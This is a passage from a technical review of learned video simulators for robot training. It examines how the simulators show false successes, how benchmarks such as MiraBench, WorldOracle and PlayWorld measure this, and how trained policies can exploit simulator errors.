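False successes appear before error has had much time to accumulate, though accumulated error surely matters in long rollouts. Xu and colleagues also trained Guo and colleagues' simulator on successes alone, then ran it for four steps, or 16 frames, on 30 failing action sequences. In 26 of them, the predicted images were closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. The test was small, and 16 frames may be too few for some failures to become obvious.

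### Why more of the same may not help

Collecting ten times as many demonstrations in the same way changes neither the share of failures nor the most a predictor can reduce its loss per episode by learning to predict them. Proposition 1 holds for any number of records.

Xu and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale. They repeated the 300 failures in the official LIBERO data until they had 822 extra training records. With the repeats, 78.3 per cent of failing sequences had a success-like value, compared with 79.5 per cent without them. Repeating old failures adds no new situations or actions, so it is a weak test of what adding new failures would do.

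A larger collection would probably help somewhat. At a failure rate of 2 per cent, going from 10,000 episodes to 100,000 raises the number of failures from 200 to 2,000, which gives the simulator more examples of slips. It would also include more cases of different people gripping similar cups differently. But skilled demonstrators avoid bad grips, so the most useful comparisons would remain rare, such as one recording of the gripper closing around the middle of a mug and another of it closing three centimetres to the left.

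## How often do current simulators show success where the robot would fail?

To count false successes, a tester has to compare what a simulator shows for a set of commands with what the real robot does with the same commands. This requires running the robot, so some testers assume the real outcome instead.

Yang and colleagues rely on such an assumption in MiraBench, their benchmark from May 2026. They start with a recorded attempt that succeeded and alter its commands so that it should fail. A simulator then gets the altered commands and the original starting image. They define optimism bias as:

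OB(W) = E[ Y(v̂⁻, g) | Y(v*⁻, g) = 0 ]

W is the simulator and g is the goal, such as getting the cup onto the shelf. v̂⁻ is the video the simulator generates from the altered commands, and v*⁻ is what would really happen. Y is 1 if the goal is reached and 0 if it isn't. E is an average over starting images, goals, and kinds and strengths of alteration. If 100 altered attempts would all fail in reality and the simulator shows 60 of them succeeding, its optimism bias is 0.6. The benchmark's tables give the reverse, failure preservation, which would be 0.4 here.

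The definition covers only attempts that fail in reality, so a simulator that showed the cup falling every time would get a perfect failure-preservation score but be useless for training.

### Six ways to spoil an attempt

The test uses nine tasks, including putting fruit on a rack, folding a cloth and pouring. It includes six kinds of alteration. The percentages in the table show when each alteration applies, measured from the start of the attempt.

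| Alteration | Change to the commands | Expected failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | Halve the left hand's commands from 40% onwards | The object slips |
| Premature release | Cut the left hand's commands to 2% of their value from 40% to 80% | The object falls on the way |
| Carry slip | Run the left hand a quarter of the attempt ahead of the arm | The hand opens too early |
| Contact oscillation | Shake both arms three times from 25% to 70% | No stable grasp |
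| Wrist tilt | Turn both wrists by 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) from 15% to 85% | A misaligned grasp |
| Overshoot | Multiply the left arm's commands by 1.3 from 10% to 75% | The hand misses the object |

Every task gets the weak grip, the premature release and one of the others.

The judge is InternVL3-78B, a vision-language model. It compares the video from the altered commands with the same simulator's video from the original commands, using seven frames from the last fifth of each. For each pair of frames, it judges whether the object is in the same general place or state. A clip counts as biased if at least four of the seven pairs match. The judge's verdicts matched human labels on 87.8 per cent of 294 clips, leaving out borderline ones.

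That is decent agreement, but two videos can be judged "same" when both show failure. If a simulator can't show the task completed even with the original commands, two videos of the same failed attempt count as optimism. The judge is also told to treat a missing object as a difference, so an apple that vanishes from the altered video counts as a preserved failure. Both problems matter most for simulators that generate poor videos.

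Other scores in the benchmark help identify those simulators. For task completion, InternVL3-78B takes 16 frames of the video generated from the original commands and classifies the task as finished or unfinished. Its labels matched human labels on 42 of 48 episodes. For object consistency, it compares ten pairs of frames to check whether the object keeps its shape, material, size and colour.

### What the twelve simulators scored

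Yang and colleagues tested 12 configurations, six that take motor commands and six that take text. "GR1" in a name means the model had further training on recordings of GR-1, a humanoid robot. 2B, 5B and 14B are model sizes in billions of parameters. All scores are out of 100.

| Simulator | Input | Task completion | Object consistency | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Commands | 14.0 | 21.3 | 48.7 |
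| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Commands | 92.0 | 43.3 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo 14B | Commands | 18.0 | 38.7 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Commands | 92.0 | 53.0 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Commands | 68.0 | 30.5 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Commands | 54.0 | 30.3 | 15.4 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 76.0 | 10.3 | 30.8 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | Text | 58.0 | 51.7 | 87.2 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | Text | 92.0 | 65.2 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96.0 | 92.0 | 56.4 |
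| WanX | Text | 70.0 | 77.2 | 46.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100.0 | 85.7 | 35.9 |

Of the six simulators that take commands, four showed much the same result after the alteration in more than 80 per cent of clips, and even the best did so in about half.

The test seems to have used only about 40 clips per score. Every failure-preservation score except one corresponds to a whole number of clips out of 39, and the exception, 17.5, corresponds to a whole number out of 40. With 39 clips, a score of 23 is compatible with a true value from about 13 to 38, so the order of the low scorers means little.

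The two groups also faced different tests. A simulator that takes commands has to predict that a half-closed hand may drop the apple. A text-conditioned model only has to depict a failure that its prompt describes, such as the robot releasing the apple before reaching the crate. That should be much easier, yet Kling showed the robot completing every ordinary task and much the same result in 64 per cent of the clips that should have failed.

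The sentences don't match the altered commands very well. For the weak grip, the text gives a force of 0.1 newtons, whereas the altered commands halve the grip. An apple weighs nearly 2 newtons, so the grip in the text is much less likely to hold it. Other sentences barely describe a failure. In the wrist-tilt example, the robot grasps the apple awkwardly and moves it to place it in the crate. In the overshoot example, the hand goes past the object, then corrects its position to grasp it. A model that followed these sentences faithfully could show a near-success and lose points for it.

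The judge may also have seen too little of each Wan video. The models generate 81 frames, but Yang and colleagues say they evaluated only the first 13, to match the simulators that take commands. If they did the same in the failure test, the judge saw about the first sixth of each video, possibly before the hand had reached the object.

Cosmos-GR1 14B is the only model in both groups. It scored 15.4 with commands and 30.8 with text, which is consistent with the text test being easier. But its object consistency was 10.3 with text, compared with 30.3 with commands, so some of the extra "failures" may be objects that changed or disappeared.

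### Why the top scorer isn't the best simulator

Wan 2.1 has by far the highest failure-preservation score, at 87.2, but it completed only 58 per cent of ordinary tasks, and its objects often changed shape or colour. The judge looks for differences between two videos, so a model whose objects often change will tend to score well. Yang and colleagues similarly warn in their pilot study that Wan 2.1's poor videos limited its ability to show a recognisable success.

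Happy Horse looks like a better all-round simulator, with 96 for task completion and 92 for object consistency, but its 56.4 for failure preservation is probably too high. In the check against human labels, the judge detected only a third of Happy Horse's biased clips. That rate can't be exact for the main test, where the judge found 17 biased clips out of 39, because it would imply 51 biased clips in total. It still suggests that the judge missed many. For Wan 2.1, the human-labelled clips included no biased ones, so the check doesn't show whether the judge would have detected any.

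In the pilot study, people also looked for optimism bias directly. This would avoid some of these problems, but the published numbers conflict. Happy Horse's bias rate is 35.7 per cent in the pilot's table but 62.1 per cent in the text, and the figures for Wan 2.1 and DreamDojo 2B disagree in a similar way. The main table is safer to rely on, despite the weaknesses of its judge.

### What further training on successes did

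After further training on GR-1 recordings, which were mostly successes, DreamDojo 2B's completion rate on ordinary tasks rose from 14 to 92 per cent. Its failure preservation fell from 48.7 to 23.1 per cent, which would be a drop from 19 clips to 9 if there were 39. Yang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training strengthens normal task execution without teaching the model to represent failure.

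This is plausible, but the 48.7 is hard to interpret. Before the extra training, the model completed only one in seven ordinary tasks, so there was usually no success for the altered commands to turn into a failure. The judge was often comparing two bad videos, and any large difference between them counted as a preserved failure. Part of the fall may be due only to the videos becoming more coherent.

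In the 14B version, failure preservation stayed at 12.8 while task completion rose from 18 to 92 per cent. So the evidence that training on successes made optimism bias worse comes from only one model size. The evidence that it didn't fix the bias is stronger, because both versions scored low on failure preservation after training, when they could complete familiar tasks. However, the benchmark's generalisation score implies that both completed only about 7 per cent of unfamiliar episodes.

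Larger models did no better. From 2B to 14B, DreamDojo fell from 48.7 to 12.8, DreamDojo-GR1 from 23.1 to 12.8, and Cosmos-GR1 from 17.5 to 15.4. Only DreamDojo's drop is clearly more than chance, and it starts from the same doubtful 48.7. I take this as evidence that increasing model size doesn't solve the problem, but not that it causes the problem.

### Would the altered commands really fail?

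These scores depend on the altered attempts failing in reality. Yang and colleagues assume that each alteration "necessarily prevents task completion" under correct physics, which seems too confident. A hand usually squeezes harder than it has to, so half the grip force may be enough to hold a light object. A hand with a tilted wrist may grasp an object awkwardly but still hold it. Four of the six alterations change only the left arm or hand, so they would not affect an apple held in the right hand.

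If an altered attempt would in fact succeed, a simulator that shows success is correct, but the benchmark counts it as biased. Let q be the share of altered attempts that would still succeed, and m the share that the judge marks as biased. Assume that the judge is accurate and that the simulator shows all the real successes as successes. Then:

m = q + (1 − q) × OB, so OB = (m − q) / (1 − q)

DreamDojo-GR1 2B has m = 0.769. Its optimism bias is 77 per cent if every altered attempt would fail, 54 per cent if half would succeed, and 23 per cent if 70 per cent would succeed. Under the same three assumptions, the 14B version's bias is 87, 74 and 57 per cent.

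In the 70 per cent case, a perfect simulator would score only 30 for failure preservation. DreamDojo 2B scored 48.7, so some of its "preserved failures" would be real successes that it wrongly showed as failures. These values of q are illustrations, and the true value for MiraBench is unknown. It probably varies a lot between alterations, since dropping an apple halfway is much more likely to make the task fail than a shaky arm is.

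Xu and colleagues instead ran the altered commands and kept only those that failed when they tested Cosmos Policy and Guo and colleagues' simulator. Both were still biased towards success on most of the failing sequences. So altered commands that were never run may well inflate MiraBench's numbers, but they can't explain the whole problem.

### Checking generated videos by execution

Text-conditioned models take no robot commands that a tester could run, so *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) infers actions from the generated video. A physics simulator executes these actions in a reconstruction of the scene, and the benchmark checks each step and the final result. A false success in the video should show up as a failed execution. But an execution can also fail because the actions were badly inferred or the simulator's physics is inaccurate, so the failure rate doesn't measure optimism bias alone.

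*WorldArena* (2026) measures both video quality and how useful a simulator is for robot tasks. According to a comparison in *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), neither WorldArena nor its successor, WorldArena 2.0, includes failed executions.

WorldOracle, from October 2026, compares each generated video with a recording of what really happened, so nobody has to guess the outcome. Duan and colleagues recorded 335 episodes, almost ten hours of video, with two kinds of two-armed robot (AgiBot G2 and YAM) and with human hands. The tasks are picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Most episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts. In the episodes that people controlled, about 40 per cent of the attempts failed. A simulator gets the first image and the recorded actions, and its video should match the recording, including the missed grasps and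 spills.

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, scores the outcomes. It writes short statements about the real image at the end of each attempt, such as "the orange is on the table", then checks whether each statement is true of the simulated image. The average share of true statements is called physical state correctness.

On AgiBot G2, GE-Sim 2.0 scored 72.5 over the first 30 seconds. The other four simulators scored between 51 and 56. Over full episodes, GE-Sim 2.0 fell to 60.3 and the others fell to between 33 and 42.

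The score pools successful and failed attempts, and simulators make mistakes in both directions, so these figures do not mean that GE-Sim 2.0 shows a false success 40 per cent of the time. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit and the simulated one picks it up. In another, the real robot closes a drawer and the simulated one leaves it open.

The score may also overstate the simulators' accuracy. It can include statements about objects the robot never touched, which are easy to get right. A simulator that gets one of four pieces of fruit on the table wrong can still score 75. When Duan and colleagues replaced the correct final image with one from before the change, physical state correctness fell by 68 per cent on average instead of dropping to nearly zero. The judge apparently gives some credit to images that show the wrong outcome.

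### The arm is right and the object is wrong

WorldOracle's clearest result for this question is that simulated arms stay closer to their real positions over time than simulated objects do. On the first 30 seconds of the AgiBot episodes, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 on this measure for the arm and 45.4 for the object, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Duan and colleagues found the same pattern in every simulator they tested, for both robots and for human hands.

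This is about what we would expect if simulators learn where commands send the arm but not what contact does to the cup. False successes are also hard to notice because the arm in the video follows the commands exactly. In the drawer example, the simulator scored 80.8 for position and zero for the outcome.

When a policy chooses the actions, one simulator can again follow positions much better than another without scoring higher on outcomes. Duan and colleagues ran π0.5 on the real AgiBot robot for 60 episodes, mostly much shorter than the others, and replayed its commands in the simulators. These commands include hesitations and corrections that a skilled person wouldn't make, so they are closer to the commands a simulator receives when a policy trains inside it. GE-Sim 2.0 followed the positions of arms and objects far better than IRASim (78.7 against 51.6) but scored slightly lower on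 outcomes (57.0 against 62.2). The difference in outcomes could easily be chance, because each score has a margin of error of about 7 points. Ctrl-World, the simulator from Guo and colleagues, scored only 27.2 on outcomes.

Duan and colleagues adapted these simulators to AgiBot G2 with 1,779 episodes, about 30 hours, in which roughly 20 per cent of attempts were failed or suboptimal. They included these attempts so that the simulators would learn what mistakes lead to. Having some failures in the training data is evidently not enough to make the simulated outcomes accurate. The benchmark doesn't show how much the failures helped, because it didn't include a version trained only on successes.

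GE-Sim 2.0's lead may partly reflect the choice of robot. AgiBot co-developed the benchmark, and GE-Sim 2.0 had been pretrained on an earlier AgiBot model. On YAM, its lead in overall score over the first 30 seconds shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8. Over full YAM episodes, Cosmos 3 scored higher on outcomes, with 62.9 to GE-Sim 2.0's 49.4.

### Longer videos drift further from reality

All the simulators got worse as the video went on. The overall score below averages the scores for outcomes, positions and the appearance of the arm and objects, again on AgiBot G2.

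| Simulator | First 30 seconds | Full episode, about two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 |

Simulators that score well at first don't always keep their lead over others. Cosmos 3 ranked second for the first minute, but IRASim had overtaken it by 70 seconds. GE-Sim 2.0 scored 86.1 over the first 10 seconds, but its score had fallen by the 30-second mark.

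Drift of this kind differs from optimism because once a simulator no longer represents the fruit correctly, it may show a success, a failure or neither. Drift also makes failures late in a long task harder to trust, because the simulated scene may no longer match the real one by then. For example, a simulator can show a robot dropping its third piece of fruit after 90 seconds only if that fruit is still in the scene.

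The 30-second scores matter more for many current uses, because the median DROID episode lasts 14.8 seconds and about 85 per cent last 30 seconds or less. Even at 30 seconds, only GE-Sim 2.0 got more than 56 per cent of the outcome statements right on AgiBot G2.

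## Does the gap harm the policies that are trained?

Training on simulators' videos mostly improves how policies perform on a real robot, sometimes by a lot, even though the simulators often get outcomes wrong.

### Large gains from generated successes

Jang and colleagues tested DreamGen on nine real tasks with three robots, including folding towels, wiping up liquid, hammering and scooping M&Ms. For nearly every task, they trained one policy on 10 to 13 demonstrations and another on the same demonstrations plus 40 to 300 generated videos.

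In a harder test, they used no demonstrations of the new tasks. They fine-tuned the video model on 2,884 recordings of a humanoid robot picking things up and putting them down. They then prompted it for videos of 14 behaviours not in the recordings, such as pouring water and ironing a shirt, and trained a policy only on those videos, 50 per behaviour. They did the same with photographs of places the robot had never worked in.

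Guo and colleagues used their simulator, Ctrl-World, to improve the policy π0.5 on instructions it handled poorly. These instructions named an object by its position or size, gave a direction for folding a towel, or involved a glove or a stapler, which the policy often didn't recognise. The researchers fine-tuned the policy on the rollouts that human judges marked as successful.

| Test on the real robot | Tasks | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
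|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGen, GR1 humanoid | 4 | 37 | 46.4 |
| DreamGen, Franka arm | 3 | 23 | 37 |
| DreamGen, SO-100 arm | 2 | 21 | 45.5 |
| DreamGen, new behaviours | 14 | 11.2 | 43.2 |
| DreamGen, new places | 13 | 0 | 28.5 |
| Ctrl-World, object named by position | 8 | 28.8 | 87.5 |
| Ctrl-World, object named by size | 4 | 43.8 | 91.3 |
| Ctrl-World, towel folded in a given direction | 4 | 57.5 | 80 |
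| Ctrl-World, unfamiliar objects | 2 | 25 | 75 |

Some DreamGen scores include partial credit, such as half a point for picking up the bottle in the pouring task. Guo and colleagues don't state how many attempts they made per task, but all their task results are multiples of 5 per cent, which would fit 20 attempts each. If so, chance can't explain the overall rise from 38.7 to 83.4 per cent, which compares about 360 attempts before with 360 after.

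Both sets of gains came from videos meant to show success. Jang and colleagues prompted their model with sentences describing completed tasks, and in their main experiments they neither added failures on purpose nor scored recovery separately. Ctrl-World did generate failures, but the judges removed them.

### Why successes were enough

A robot can fail by going for the wrong object, or by going for the right one and fumbling. Guo and colleagues scored these separately when they ran three public policies on seven kinds of real task. Averaged over the 21 combinations of policy and task, the robot attempted the task it had been given 57 per cent of the time and succeeded 53 per cent of the time. In about nine in ten failures, therefore, it never properly started on that task.

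A video of success is good training data for teaching a policy which object an instruction refers to, because it pairs the instruction with the right object. The policy can benefit even if the video shows no failures. In tests by Guo and colleagues, training raised success from 5 to 90 per cent when the instruction asked for the object at the top right. The robot's grasping is unlikely to have improved 18-fold, so the policy had presumably learned which object the instruction meant. Guo and colleagues expect their simulator to be too inaccurate to improve how well the policy physically carries out instructions it already follows.

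DreamGen's new behaviours are similar. A policy trained only to move objects from one place to another hasn't learned to iron, so even a mediocre example helps a lot. The videos help by adding scenes and behaviours, and they can do this without showing what to do when the iron tips over.

An ordinary success rate can't reveal whether a policy has learned to recover. Let m be the share of attempts in which the robot makes a serious mistake, and r the share of those mistakes it recovers from. Then:

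success rate = 1 − m(1 − r)

A robot that makes a mistake in 30 per cent of attempts and never recovers succeeds 70 per cent of the time, as does one that makes a mistake in 60 per cent of attempts and recovers from half of them. Clean generated data could raise the success rate by making mistakes rarer, even if the robot still never recovers from one.

Some evidence even suggests that video models that reliably show success are better for training policies. Jang and colleagues compared eight video models and found that those with higher scores for following instructions and for plausible physics tended to produce better policies. However, four of the eight had no training on the robot in question and almost never showed the instructed task, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between usable and unusable models.

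A simulator can also underestimate a policy. In all 21 of Guo and colleagues' combinations, the policy succeeded less often in Ctrl-World than on the real robot, averaging 32 per cent in simulation and 53 per cent in reality. The worst case was closing a laptop, where π0.5 succeeded in 70 per cent of real attempts and 5 per cent of simulated ones. The same simulator could still produce false successes, for example by showing a badly gripped cup rising. If engineers keep only successes, these false successes enter the training set, while false failures just waste some computing time.

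### Letting a robot play overnight

These results show that generated successes are useful, but they don't show what happens when a simulator gets failures wrong. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *PlayWorld*, because they changed the recordings used to train the simulator and then trained policies inside it.

Yin and colleagues collected the recordings by letting a robot arm play. A vision-language model received the camera image and proposed a task, such as "push the object forward", and π0.5 attempted it. The proposals varied the verbs and the names of objects because unfamiliar wording makes the policy behave less predictably, which produces missed grasps, collisions and slips. When an object drifted towards the edge of the workspace, the next instruction was to bring it back. The robot could run unattended for up to eight hours. The recordings total 30 hours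 of play with a bowl, a carrot and a toy polar bear, with two blocks, and with a towel.

They then compared simulators that had each trained on six hours of one kind of recording: human demonstrations, human play, or robot play. In human play, a person steered the robot and moved the objects around freely. All the simulators started from a version already trained on DROID, which includes failures, so even the one trained on demonstrations had seen some. Because the experiment varies only the final stage of training, it may understate how much failures matter.

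For the test, people sorted 533 clips of real attempts, most of them made by policies, into six categories. Yin and colleagues gave each simulator the opening frames and the real commands, then compared its video with the recording. The table gives the simulators' scores on LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two images look. A lower score means the video looks more like the recording.

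| Type of clip | Clips | Human demonstrations, 6 h | Human play, 6 h | Robot play, 6 h | Robot play, 30 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 98 | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 88 | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Slide | 76 | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Slip | 89 | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Deformation | 90 | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Collision | 92 | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

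Training a simulator on six hours of robot play instead of six hours of demonstrations reduced its error by only 2 per cent on successes, but by 8 per cent on deformations, 13 to 14 per cent on slips, slides and collisions, and 18 per cent on missed grasps. This is the pattern to expect if a simulator learns little from demonstrations except what success looks like.

But LPIPS doesn't measure whether the simulator got the outcome right. The demonstration-trained simulator scored better on missed grasps than on successes, probably because little in the image moves when a gripper closes on air. Yet Yin and colleagues report that invented successes were the most common mistake in the simulators trained on human data. The scores are useful for comparing simulators on the same kind of clip, but not for comparing one kind of clip with another. They also have no margins of error, and on another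 image measure (PSNR) the demonstration-trained simulator scored very slightly better on collisions.

Increasing the play data from 6 to 30 hours reduced the simulator's error most on successes, by 13 per cent. Error fell by only 3 per cent on missed grasps and rose slightly on collisions. Six hours of varied play had apparently taught the simulator most of what it would learn about missed grasps. Yin and colleagues then changed the order of training without adding data. They ranked the clips by how different they looked from successful demonstrations and gradually trained more on the unusual ones. This lowered the error to 0.072 on collisions and 0.070 on slips, but raised it to 0.066 on missed grasps.

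### Predicting how 18 policies would do

Yin and colleagues also ran policies inside the simulators. They trained 18 policies, varying the number and quality of the demonstrations so that some policies were good and others failed in different ways. Each policy made 20 attempts on the real robot and 50 in each simulator.

Success rates in the PlayWorld simulator had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones, but with only 18 policies, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.95. A constant error also wouldn't lower the correlation, so a simulator that added 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate could still have a correlation of 1. Yin and colleagues also compared the kinds of failure for several policies and found, reassuringly, that the simulated mix broadly matched the real one. The simulators trained on human data reproduced only a narrow set of failures. When a policy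 did something unfamiliar, these simulators tended to show a familiar outcome or a garbled one.

Human play gave the worst predictions, often with blurry images, even though it had beaten demonstrations on every category except success in the image test. Yin and colleagues suggest that a person's play differs too much from what a policy does. A person pushing a carrot around makes many unusual contacts, but perhaps few of the nearly correct grasps that a half-trained policy makes. Robot play contains such grasps because a policy produced it.

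If this explanation is right, a simulator needs to be trained specifically on failures that follow from the actions a policy is likely to take. But the finding comes from one six-hour set of human play, so it could also reflect how those people played.

### Reinforcement learning in a good and a bad simulator

For the reinforcement-learning test, Yin and colleagues started with weak policies, each trained on 5 to 10 demonstrations. These were diffusion policies, which refine random noise over several steps into a chunk of commands. The training method, DSRL, leaves the policy unchanged and trains a small additional network to choose the starting noise. The robot is therefore still limited to actions the original policy could produce, but it can take the better ones more often.

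The reward came from a network trained on demonstrations to estimate how far the task had progressed. If p(s) is the estimated progress in situation s, the reward at step t is:

r_t = p(s_{t+1}) − p(s_t)

The rewards over an attempt add up to p(last situation) − p(first situation), apart from a small discount for later steps, because the terms in between cancel. The policy is therefore rewarded for reaching images in which the task looks nearly finished. If the simulator shows a carrot rising out of the bowl after a bad grasp, the policy gets the full reward for it.

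Training in the PlayWorld simulator improved the policy's success on the real robot and taught it recoveries that the demonstrations didn't show, such as scooping up an object. Training in the demonstration-based simulator helped less and became unstable. Where that simulator didn't show failures, the policy exploited the error, and its success on the real robot fell. This is the most direct evidence so far that missing failures can harm a trained policy.

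The size of the effect is less clear. Yin and colleagues report improvements of "up to 65%", in one place over the original policy and in another over training in the baseline simulator. It is unclear from their wording whether they mean percentage points or relative gains. They tested each version of a policy 20 times, so a gain of 65 percentage points would mean 13 more successes. If a policy started with 8 successes, a relative gain of 65 per cent would mean about five more.

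The two simulators may also have differed in how much data they were trained on. Yin and colleagues collected 30 hours of robot play and 6 hours of demonstrations, and they describe matching the two at six hours only for the image test. However, they report that simulators trained on human data gained little from additional hours, which makes the amount of data a less likely explanation. They present results for two tasks.

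In their appendix, Yin and colleagues describe several runs with the baseline simulators in which the policy partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned a high simulated reward. This evidently doesn't always ruin a policy, since these policies "often still transferred well to the real robot". The researchers suspect that the policies had also learned something useful, and that some of the nonsensical actions belonged to imagined situations that never came up on the real robot. They also found that long training could make real success fall while simulated success kept rising, so the simulated success rate can't be relied on to show when a policy is getting worse. They recommend stopping early on the basis of real tests.

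### How training finds a simulator's mistakes

The problem predates video simulators for robots. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned simulator of a level based on the video game *Doom*. The agent learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing properly, but this was useless in the real game. Making the simulator's predictions more random made such tricks less reliable. Yin and colleagues also report that some randomness in the simulated outcomes led to more robust policies.

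This does not require intent. Suppose a policy trying to pick up a cup uses a normal grip in 98 per cent of attempts and an odd grip near the rim in the other 2 per cent. The normal grip works 60 per cent of the time, both in reality and in the simulator. The odd grip works 5 per cent of the time in reality but 90 per cent of the time in the simulator.

At first, comparing the simulator with the real robot barely reveals the error. The policy succeeds in 60.6 per cent of simulated attempts and 58.9 per cent of real ones.

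Now suppose the engineer keeps the successful simulated attempts and trains the policy to copy them exactly. Each round multiplies the odds of the odd grip by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5:

| Rounds of training | Share of odd grips | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 61% | 59% |
| 1 | 3% | 61% | 58% |
| 10 | 54% | 76% | 30% |

After ten rounds, the simulated results look much better, but the real success rate has halved. Reinforcement learning updates the policy differently but has the same feedback loop, in which the policy does more of whatever the simulator rewards and is then rewarded for it again.

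The example also suggests how vulnerable each training method is to the simulator's errors. In DreamGen, the policy never acts in the simulator, so it can't learn to exploit those errors. The policy will copy the false grasps in some videos, but they don't become more common during training. The method's main weakness is that the videos may not show any recoveries. Guo and colleagues selected rollouts once, which corresponds to one round in the table. Even one round can add many false successes to the training data if the policy rarely succeeds.

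Reinforcement learning is by far the most exposed, but it also has the most to gain from a simulator that shows failures correctly.

### Training the simulator on the policy's own failures

In WMPO, Zhu and colleagues try to prevent exploitation by fine-tuning the learned simulator on attempts by the policy they want to improve. Their main test used a physics simulator in place of the real world and had four tasks: making coffee, stacking blocks, assembling three pieces and fitting a square onto a stick. The starting policy succeeded in 33.6 per cent of attempts, so about two thirds of the recordings would have been failures typical of this policy.

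WMPO raised average success to 47.1 per cent with 128 recorded attempts and to 57.6 per cent with 1,280. Zhu and colleagues also trained the policy directly on pairs of its own recorded successes and failures, using a method called DPO, but this reached only 37.3 and 42.4 per cent. The same number of real attempts, failures included, therefore led to higher success when they went into a simulator that could generate new attempts.

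Zhu and colleagues also describe a recovery in the square task. The starting policy sometimes hit the stick and kept pushing until time ran out. The demonstrations contained no collisions, so it had no example to follow. After training in the simulator, the policy lifted the square, realigned it and put it on the stick. Failure data should make this kind of recovery possible, but this is only one example, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the policy recovered.

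On a real robot, with a clearance of 5 millimetres, the starting policy succeeded in 16 of 30 attempts (53 per cent), DPO in 18 (60 per cent) and WMPO in 21 (70 per cent). These differences are encouraging but could easily be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues don't test WMPO without this fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much it contributed. The recordings also train the classifier that judges success, so some of the gain from 1,280 attempts may come from a more accurate classifier.

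Fine-tuning the simulator once doesn't remove the risk either. The policy in the example above uses the odd grip in 2 per cent of attempts, so 128 recordings would contain it two or three times on average. If it used the grip once in 1,000 attempts, there would be an 88 per cent chance that none of the recordings contained it. Training could still make the grip common later. Zhu and colleagues show one real attempt in which the square gets stuck and the simulator doesn't reproduce this. They say such errors are relatively rare, but even a rare error is enough to harm a policy that can learn to repeat it.

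A better protection is to keep collecting real attempts as the policy changes. Once the odd grip is common, new recordings will show it failing, and the simulator can learn from them. Zhu and colleagues tried this on block stacking. They collected 128 attempts, trained the policy, and then collected another 128 with the improved policy. Success kept rising with this method, whereas DPO did not improve from round to round.

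### Limiting how much the policy relies on the simulator

RISE, the system that sorted bricks from a conveyor belt, has other safeguards. Yang and colleagues let the policy take at most two consecutive chunks of actions starting from each recorded image, because errors build up in longer videos. They also mix in recorded data throughout training.

The robot's success on the bricks depended heavily on how much of the training data was recorded rather than generated. It succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts when 60 per cent of the data was recorded, and in 30 per cent when 90 per cent was recorded. When only 10 per cent was recorded, it succeeded in 5 per cent of attempts, far below the 35 per cent of a policy that only imitated demonstrations. Generated data can therefore seriously harm a policy. Yang and colleagues think the policy forgot what it had learned from the recordings. It might also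 have learned the simulator's errors, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Generated images helped when used in the right proportion. In another comparison, the policy succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts on the bricks when it practised new actions only from recorded images, and in 70 per cent when it could also continue from images the simulator generated. The generated images let it practise in situations that its own actions had led to, as DAgger does with a human expert. Some of those situations would follow a fumbled grasp, but Yang and colleagues don't report how many, or whether the policy got better at recovering from them.

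### The experiment that is still missing

PlayWorld shows that a policy can get worse when its simulator doesn't show failures, and WMPO and RISE show that policies can improve a lot in simulators trained on failures. None of the main experiments in these papers varies only whether the generated data includes failures. That would require training two policies on the same amount of generated data, with failures in only one of the sets, and comparing how often each policy recovers.

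For imitation learning, engineers could use a simulator that had passed a check against real failures to generate many rollouts from the same starting images. They would train one policy only on smooth attempts. For a second policy, they would replace some of those with attempts in which the robot missed or dropped the object and then recovered, cutting out the mistake itself. Both datasets would need the same number of frames and the same mix of tasks.

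Reinforcement learning needs a different experiment, because it can't learn from a group of attempts that all succeed. The engineers would train two simulators on equal hours of recordings of the same policy. One set of recordings would include the policy's failures, and the other would replace them with more successes. Everything else would stay the same, including the model that scores the attempts, so that the engineers don't mistake its errors for the simulator's.

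The test on the real robot should then include failure states. The experimenter would lay the cup on its side, start the gripper closed beside it, or loosen the grip on the way to the shelf, and count how often the robot still finished the task. The experimenter would also need to run ordinary attempts, in case the policy had become better at recovering from mistakes but worse at avoiding them.

Such a test needs more attempts than studies in this field usually run. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the recovery rate from 40 to 60 per cent would require about 95 attempts per policy. With 20 attempts per policy, as in PlayWorld, the chance would be about 25 per cent.

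## How can a simulator be taught to predict failure?

A simulator trained on recordings that show only one action in each situation can fit them without learning what the action does. One remedy is to put the robot back in the same situation, change the action and record what happens. Xu and colleagues used this idea in a method called CureWM. It changes only the training data, so engineers can apply it to a simulator that others have already trained and released.

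### Spoiling good demonstrations

CureWM starts with a successful demonstration, such as a gripper carrying a cup to a shelf. The researchers pick a moment and alter the commands from then on, using MiraBench's six alterations. Each alteration comes in several strengths, so the grip might be slightly too weak in one version and far too weak in another. The robot then runs every version from the original starting position. Each of these runs is called a counterfactual replay.

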